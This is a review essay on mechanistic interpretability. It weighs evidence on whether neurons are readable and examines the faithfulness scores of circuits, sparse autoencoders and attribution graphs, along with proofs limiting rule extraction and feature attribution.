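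In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many small sub-networks. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those sub-networks to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

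This partly answers a problem with the image experiments, in which people learned about a neuron's extreme responses but little about its ordinary ones. Tigges and colleagues also concentrate on strong activations (above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd), but they have evidence that the model depends much less on weaker ones. Among these strong activations, they found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

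They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. That test is fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, so a neuron for Colorado might pass with a description as vague as "American places". In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way.

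*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap put these contributions into words with the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

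One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons could detect harmful text.

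The low figures from 2023 and the high ones from 2026 come from different models and measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show the rate of progress.

| Work | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An older language model | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A one-layer language model | Median neuron's score on a rubric | 0 out of 14 |
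| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Open language models | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

Some evidence favors dictionaries. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find curve detectors for angles that fell into gaps between the known neurons. Because a curve at a missing angle is related to the neighboring curves, this is weak evidence for the arbitrary packing that Cammarata disputes. But it suggests that a list of neurons can leave out features, even in the best-studied family.

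Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, where overlapping features would interfere too much. On this view, researchers gave up on neurons too early but still need a way to separate features in the residual stream. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, similarly predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will use different tools for neurons, the residual stream and attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

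### Naming the parts and explaining the behavior

The essay attracted extravagant praise, but MIT Technology Review also collected objections, which *Media Monitor* summarizes. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who has defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies mathematical ways of explaining networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work inside, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already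 Clean'* (2026).

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are less contradictory than they look, because labeling a neuron is different from explaining what a network does. A label for the "John" neuron describes what it adds to the running total. The label alone isn't enough to predict whether the model, asked who wrote a certain Gospel, will answer "John", answer "Mark" or decline to answer, because that also depends on what all the other neurons and the attention layers add.

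*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Hilton's colleague at ARC, Winer (2026), describes how much more an explanation might have to provide. Winer hopes to use facts about the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. A complete set of labels might be a useful place to start, but it would not produce that estimate.

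The number of neurons involved makes the step from labels to explanations harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 2% to 4% of those 286,000 were as obscure as the leftover poles in Qwen3-32B, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons would be unexplained at every token.

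The same group found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out a sub-network that is always switched on. With that sub-network included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% when they are all ranked together. The model's neurons are still sparse by this measure, but less so than Goodfire reported.

testingthewaters asks for a different kind of evidence: whether an explanation predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations better than simply reading the prompt would. The post suggests trying nonsense text, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and patterns that it has to learn from the prompt itself. Good descriptions of how neurons respond to ordinary text could fail all of these.

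Cammarata has conceded some of this, telling MIT Technology Review that some people have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's "hunch" seems too harsh now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements, but those measurements mostly concern the labels. They don't yet justify the hope that people can understand a whole language model by studying its neurons.

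### When the pessimists may have been wrong

The old verdict on neurons shaped years of research but rested on little evidence: one circuit, some puzzling neurons, tiny networks that showed what was possible, and low scores from the tools of 2023. There was also reason to doubt it from the start. In *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, published in 2020, members of the circuits team noted some messy neurons near the input and suspected poor training. They pointed out that InceptionV1 predated batch norm and Adam, which make deep networks much easier to train well. Both techniques were standard by 2020, but Cammarata's comparison with a retrained network came six years later.

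Forecasters already discount a research program's optimistic claims, and this case suggests they should be as careful with its pessimistic ones. A negative result from one aging system is weak evidence about newer ones, especially if nobody has tried the obvious fix. The negative conclusion also became harder to question once it was used to justify a new program, because people building dictionaries had little reason to return to the neurons.

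Adopting the opposite verdict on similar terms would be rash. Much of the new evidence comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% claim. The share of neurons with one main function will most likely fall when outsiders set the thresholds, but stay far above 1.7%.

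## How much of a model's behavior circuits and sparse features reproduce

Researchers who say they have found a circuit are claiming to know which parts of a model produce a given behavior, which even a correct label for every neuron would not show. They can test the claim by replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behavior remains. The results depend heavily on the details of the test, and the best-known circuit in a language model has scored 87%, 50% and 22% on different versions of it.

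### Replacing everything outside the circuit

Most circuits found in language models consist of *attention heads*. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point, collects information from the ones with high weights, and adds it to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

*Ablation* replaces a part's activation to remove the information it carries. Setting the activation to zero can break the model for irrelevant reasons, because later parts may depend on its usual value. Researchers can instead use its average over many inputs (*mean ablation*) or its value on a different input (*resample ablation*).

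Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They built their test sentences from 15 such templates and proposed that the model works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has appeared before.
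2. Other heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
3. *Name-mover* heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, which is 18% of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues count a head separately at each position in the sentence, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of the total.

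"Interpretability in the Wild" scored its circuit by *logit difference*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to "Mary" and "John". The whole model averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit lowered the average to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

The 87% applies only to how the model chooses between two names, with much of the rest of the model working normally. Wang and colleagues replaced the ablated heads' outputs with averages from sentences that had the same templates but three unrelated names, so the averages could still carry the information that a name should come next. They also left the MLP blocks running and didn't study them, although the model can't do the task without the later ones.

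A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was clearly less complete, yet it came within 0.1 of the whole model's score. They also tested their full circuit by looking for groups of heads whose removal affected it and the whole model differently. Random groups revealed little, but a targeted search found groups whose removal made the two differ by up to 87% of the original logit difference. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that later parts of the model compensate for missing heads in several model families, though imperfectly and to a degree that varies by prompt.

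The circuit helped predict a mistake. The model relies on detecting which name is repeated, so also repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

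### How the test changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seven earlier circuit studies each used a different method. It then retested the indirect-object circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating heads at every position.

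The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before calculating a percentage or calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the first method gives the circuit 100%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave the lower figure. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

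Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so there should have been no dispute about the correct circuit. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information but resampling leaves it intact, so a circuit's score cannot be interpreted without knowing which test produced it. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

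Circuits can also include unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation tests which parts of a model matter, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both by replacing activations inside the circuit as well as outside it, in every way that shouldn't hurt the model's performance if the explanation is correct.

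Suppose someone claims that a network sounds an alarm if either of two readings is above 3, with part A checking the first reading and part B the second. When the readings are 5 and 1, causal scrubbing replaces A's activation with the one from another input whose first reading is above 3, such as 8. It replaces B's activation with the one from an input whose second reading is 3 or less. The rest of the network gets activations from random inputs. If the claim is right, the alarm should work as well as before. If A actually responds to how far the first reading is above 3, the alarm may work less well.

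Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, first tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Explanations of different parts of the model recovered 84% to 88% of its performance, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. These percentages are inflated because 0% was set at the very high loss the model has when the labels are shuffled. At 72%, the loss was 1.22, while always predicting a 26% chance that the parentheses balance, the rate at which they actually did, would have given a loss of about 0.57.

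Variengien, who had helped discover the indirect-object circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it. The average logit difference fell to 50% of the original, and to 22% in a stricter version that also limited which paths through the MLP blocks could carry information. The results varied widely between sentences. He concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought based on the 87% figure, but he did not consider the result low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims.

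### Induction heads

An *induction head* continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Dursley" occurs early in a story and the model later reads "Durs", the head attends to the "ley" that followed the earlier "Durs" and makes "ley" more likely to come next. In the simplest account, this takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to the token marked "Durs", which is "ley", and copies it.

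Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be responsible for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They studied 34 models and found that induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. They rated the evidence for their proposal as strong and causal in small models without MLP blocks, but as medium and correlational in large models.

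The finding that induction heads exist and contribute to copying has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small models it covers. Removing the strongest one clearly impaired copying in three of them but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 models, and removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least comparable damage. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced two models to guessing on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with a built-in copying component developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, as expected if the heads' function is to copy.

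The simple account of how induction heads work did less well. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion to Redwood Research's main post, tested it in a two-layer model. The account recovered only 35% of what the induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. A revised account, in which the heads compare the last three tokens instead of one and also use information from several other heads in the first layer, recovered 86%. When asked, some of the researchers who did the original work on induction heads had guessed the 35% figure roughly correctly, so they apparently already regarded the first account as a simplification.

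Whether the broader claim about in-context learning holds depends on what the term means. Olsson and colleagues measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many other researchers mean *few-shot learning*, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested few-shot learning in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that it depended mainly on *function-vector heads*, which represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite of this word". Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters harmed few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads.

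By Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, although the margin shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. The original discovery therefore holds, but induction heads are not the main mechanism of few-shot learning in these larger models.

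### A circuit in a much larger model

All of these circuits were in small models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. It examined only the last part of how the model answers multiple-choice questions, when it has worked out the right answer and has to find its letter. The questions came from six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

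Lieberum and colleagues found where Chinchilla carries out the last step of answering a multiple-choice question, but explained only part of how that step works. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, 45 were enough to transfer most of its performance from one question to another. The most interesting heads seemed to locate the Nth item in a list and copy its label. A simplified version of these heads, based on this account, worked as well as the originals when the labels were A, B, C and D, but recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random letters.

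### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders approach coverage from the other direction. Instead of explaining one behavior from start to finish, they try to describe everything a model represents at one layer. An SAE reconstructs the activations x as a weighted sum of feature directions plus a fixed offset, x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ. In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimizes the average of

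‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes feature activations, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate. If the activations consist of one feature with a direction of length 1 and a strength of 1, the SAE minimizes (1 − z)² + λz, where z is its estimate of the strength. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the estimated strength is 0.9 instead of 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features.

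Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Each accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, using fewer than 300 features per token on average. The largest had 34 million features, but about 65% of them never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

A small error in the activations can still matter a lot to the model. Researchers therefore replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as *loss recovered*:

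(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be scored by the fraction of the model's loss it recovers, (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L), where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, and L₀ is its loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

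A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score high on loss recovered and still leave a model performing like one trained with far less compute. The score compares the SAE with setting a whole layer to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost any replacement scores well. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. An SAE that gives a loss of 2.2 has recovered 98% of the difference. But if ten times as much training compute lowers a model's loss by about 10%, a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of 2.2. Even a loss of 3.0, which would indicate a far weaker model, would score 90%.

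Equivalent compute is the more informative measure, but a figure of 10% doesn't mean the SAE explains a tenth of GPT-4. Each further improvement in a large model takes so much compute that missing a few important features could account for the whole drop in equivalent compute. The error might also be worse than it looks, because much text is easy to predict and a model might lose a lot of its internal structure without predicting much worse on average. These figures are also for an SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through the model requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors can add up.

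Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that a dictionary explains the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would reproduce the model's behavior exactly without explaining it.

Work from 2026 gives little reason to think these problems have gone away. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual researcher's log, reports small experiments in which reconstruction scores rose with model size while the SAEs preserved the models' behavior less well. Anthropic's researchers use SAE features to investigate worrying transcripts, but Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) note in the company's *Circuits Updates* that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. They tried averaging the model's activations over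 a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. A language model chose the resulting features as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. But the features were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features. The method makes transcripts easier to study, but these tests don't measure how much of the model's behavior the features reproduce.

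### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers combined circuits and sparse features in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built what they call a *replacement model* and used it to draw an *attribution graph* for each prompt:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an SAE, it turns activations into a few active features, but it uses them to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks in the same layer and all later ones.
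2. They put the transcoder in place of the model's MLP blocks, keeping the original attention heads.
3. For one prompt, they fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model and add *error terms* for whatever the features miss.
4. They calculate how strongly each word, feature and error term affects later features and the output, then remove the weak connections to leave a readable graph.

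After step 2, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model about half the time. After step 3 the two match exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is a large part of what the indirect-object circuit was meant to explain.

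The researchers checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step that wasn't in the prompt.

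"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reported that its attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. They also chose the prompts, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much of the model's ordinary behavior they could explain.

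### Whether coverage has grown

Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier work had given a "near-complete account" of small models with one or two attention layers. The long-term hope was to do the same for the largest models.

| Explanation | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account of induction, 2022 | Two-layer model | Induction heads' contribution to predictions | 35% (86% after revision) |
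| Indirect-object circuit, 2022 | GPT-2 small | Average logit difference | 87% with mean ablation, 50% or 22% with causal scrubbing |
| Account of answer-letter heads, 2023 | Chinchilla | Loss recovered with random letters as labels | A third to a half |
| SAE with 16 million features, 2024 | GPT-4 | Equivalent training compute | 10% |
| Replacement model, 2025 | Anthropic research model | Same next token as the original | About half |
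| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts with a satisfying account | About a quarter |

The range of behavior that researchers can study has clearly grown. In 2022, explaining how GPT-2 small handled one type of sentence was a major project. By 2025, researchers could use the same general approach to trace parts of a commercial model's arithmetic, rhyming and factual recall. But the reported percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether explanations have become more complete. The closest figure from 2026, Goodfire's 73% repair score for its neuron descriptions, measures one neuron at a time, so it is weak evidence of how well the descriptions would work if they replaced many neurons at once.

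Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that its core contribution was negative results, and that he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. His standard is demanding, and a partial explanation can still predict a mistake or reveal an intermediate step. But judging by the scores, a full account of a large model does not appear close. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues proposed a common framework for evaluating such explanations and still listed incompleteness among the field's open problems.

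## Proofs about what explanations can guarantee

When an explanation scores badly, a better method might still do well. Proofs can sometimes rule this out, because a theorem covers every method of a certain kind, including those nobody has invented yet. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and many theorems about explanations concern the worst case. They show that a method fails on *some* network, which may be very different from the networks people train.

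### Exact rules are hard to find

Zhou reports that Mostefa Golea proved in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is *NP-hard* in many cases. This means the task is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast as the problems grow. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

A later proof, in Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), shows more clearly where the difficulty comes from. It concerns the seemingly easier task of checking whether an already extracted rule is true of the network. The proof starts from a puzzle in which switches must be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition names three switch settings and is met if at least one of them holds. Wurm turns the puzzle into a network with one neuron per condition, which can output 1 only if its condition is met. The last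 neuron adds up these outputs and subtracts one less than the number of conditions. With five conditions it subtracts 4, so it reaches 1 only if all five are met together. The rule "the output always stays below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so anyone who could quickly check every rule on every network could quickly solve all these puzzles.

Exact extraction has the same problem. A complete list of rules for when the output reaches 1 would be empty if the puzzle had no solution, so a fast way to produce the list would also solve the puzzle.

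The proofs do not rule out methods with more modest goals. TREPAN produces approximate trees, and Thrun's interval checks guarantee only the rules they confirm. Restricting the network also helps. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2018) uses a design in which each neuron in the first layer receives a single input and outputs a step function of it. The network's answer can then change only at known values of each input, so an algorithm can extract rules in a reasonable time that match the network on every training example. On new examples, the rules may disagree with the network, or no rule may apply.

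### Exact rules can be very long

A second limit holds without any unproved assumption about which problems are hard to solve. It concerns writing ordinary if-then rules for a neuron that is on when more than half of its inputs are on. The last column of the table gives the total number of conditions across all the rules, which is how *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) measures the complexity of an M-of-N rule.

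| Inputs | Inputs that must be on | Ordinary rules needed | Conditions in those rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 20 | 11 | 167,960 | 1,847,560 |
| 30 | 16 | 145,422,675 | 2,326,762,800 |

At one rule per second, reading the list for 30 inputs would take more than four and a half years.

No shorter list of rules would work. Suppose exactly 16 of the 30 inputs are on. The neuron is then on, so some rule has to apply, and that rule can't require any of the other 14 inputs to be on. If it required only 15 of the 16, it would also apply when just those 15 were on, and the neuron would then be off. So the rule has to require all 16, and every different set of 16 inputs needs its own rule.

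This limit comes from using ordinary rules, since an M-of-N rule describes the same neuron in one line. Alexander and Mozer found an efficient way to pick the symbolic expression that best matches a single neuron's weights. But a network combines many neurons, and a compact description of each one doesn't guarantee a compact description of the whole. Knowing everything the network does doesn't help much either. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gave a new proof that finding the shortest list of ordinary rules is NP-hard even when the correct output for every possible input is given.

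The counting argument is more relevant to what went wrong with rule extraction than the hardness proofs are. Craven's algorithm ran without trouble on the promoter networks, but those networks seemed to weigh many positions at once, and a function of that kind takes a great many rules to write down.

### The same attribution for opposite behavior

Integrated gradients and SHAP became popular partly because they provably have attractive properties. Both are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the change in output from the reference input (or from the average output, if there are several references). Both are also linear, meaning here that if a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a method with both properties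 cannot reliably answer some of the questions people use it for.

Suppose two models use the dose of a drug and a patient's age to predict how well the patient will recover. They use age in the same way but use dose differently.

| Dose | Model A adds | Model B adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

Model A adds one point per unit of the drug. Model B adds two points per unit up to a dose of 3, then subtracts two for each further unit, as it might if it had learned that high doses are toxic. The patient's dose is 4 and the reference dose is 0. Linearity lets us ignore age, and completeness then fixes the dose's attribution at 4 − 0 = 4 in both models. But increasing the dose to 5 raises the prediction in model A and lowers it in model B.

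Anyone who sees only the attributions has to treat the two models alike. If they answer "a higher dose helps" with probability *p*, they are right about model A with probability *p* and about model B with probability 1 − *p*. These two probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin.

The theorem extends this to any two ways a model might behave near an input. It assumes that the references include values outside the input's neighborhood and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that neighborhood and another way outside it. Most neural networks are that flexible. The proof keeps the behavior near the input fixed and changes the function farther away to give the attribution any desired value.

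The plain gradient does distinguish the two models, since it is 1 for model A and −2 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. It can easily mislead about larger changes.

### Attributions on trained networks

Training may rarely produce pairs of models like these. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. They then checked how accurately both could be inferred from each attribution method. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables,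 but on images every method was close to guessing.

The image result is less damning than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map. The results for tabular data are harder to dismiss. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, on average across a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

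They give a medical example of this kind of inference. A 2021 study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem may not strictly cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either kept or dropped. The inference is still unsafe, because if dropping a criterion helps in some combinations of criteria and does equal harm in others, the effects can average to zero.

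A narrower question can be answered more simply by running the model again. In the drug example, running it with a dose of 5 gives the answer. More generally, suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in one feature could ever move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, *n* randomly chosen runs detect this with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs are enough for about 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features can act together. Ten features need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%, which is still practical for many purposes.

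*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses another hope, that a ranking of features will stay the same when a model is retrained. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models may rely mainly on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from model to model, unless it leaves the two features unranked. A proof checker has confirmed the four-line core argument.

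### Many circuits for the same small network

Circuit researchers face these ambiguities too, even though they look inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's own criteria pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate, or at least a very large number of them. The paper counts explanations rather than proving a general theorem, but one network with several explanations that meet the criteria is enough to show that the criteria don't guarantee a unique one.

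The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes whether exactly one input is on. They first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that did the whole task perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 such readings per circuit.

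Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are on. Someone who sets the threshold between 0 and 1 will label the neuron "at least one is on", while someone who sets it between 1 and 2 will label it "both are on". The activations fit both labels. The labels in a circuit must also be consistent with each other, but with several neurons, many combinations are.

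Next, they reversed the order, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each might be implemented. In a test resembling causal scrubbing, they swapped in activations from other inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

These totals probably exaggerate the variety, because they count two circuits separately even if they differ only by one unimportant connection or implement the same algorithm in different places. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test, because a researcher who had tried only one would have reported a success.

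As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

By contrast, training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, significantly reduced the number of explanations for each gate. Further gates made no clear difference. This gives some support to the reply that large models may be less ambiguous than toy ones because they learn many more tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

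### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that one could likewise accept more than one circuit as an explanation of a network, and ask only that an explanation help people predict what the network does and change it.

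This is a good reply when the explanations make the same predictions. The small network has only four basic inputs, so two explanations that match on all four can differ little in what they predict. A language model has practically unlimited inputs, and researchers test an explanation on a tiny share of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. It therefore matters which explanation is right when the goal is assurance about untested situations.

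*Dead Salmons* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network, and they need different remedies. Sometimes the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, and allowing only simple ones helps. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient alone, like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. A preference for simplicity may then hide one of these mechanisms, and researchers need more targeted interventions instead.

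### When the proofs arrived

Golea presented his proof in 1996, the year of Craven's thesis, early enough to serve as a warning. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that the first method appeared in 1988, many more followed in the 1990s, and the field then declined. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), including Golea, called for a consistent theory to replace "a disparate collection of empirical results".

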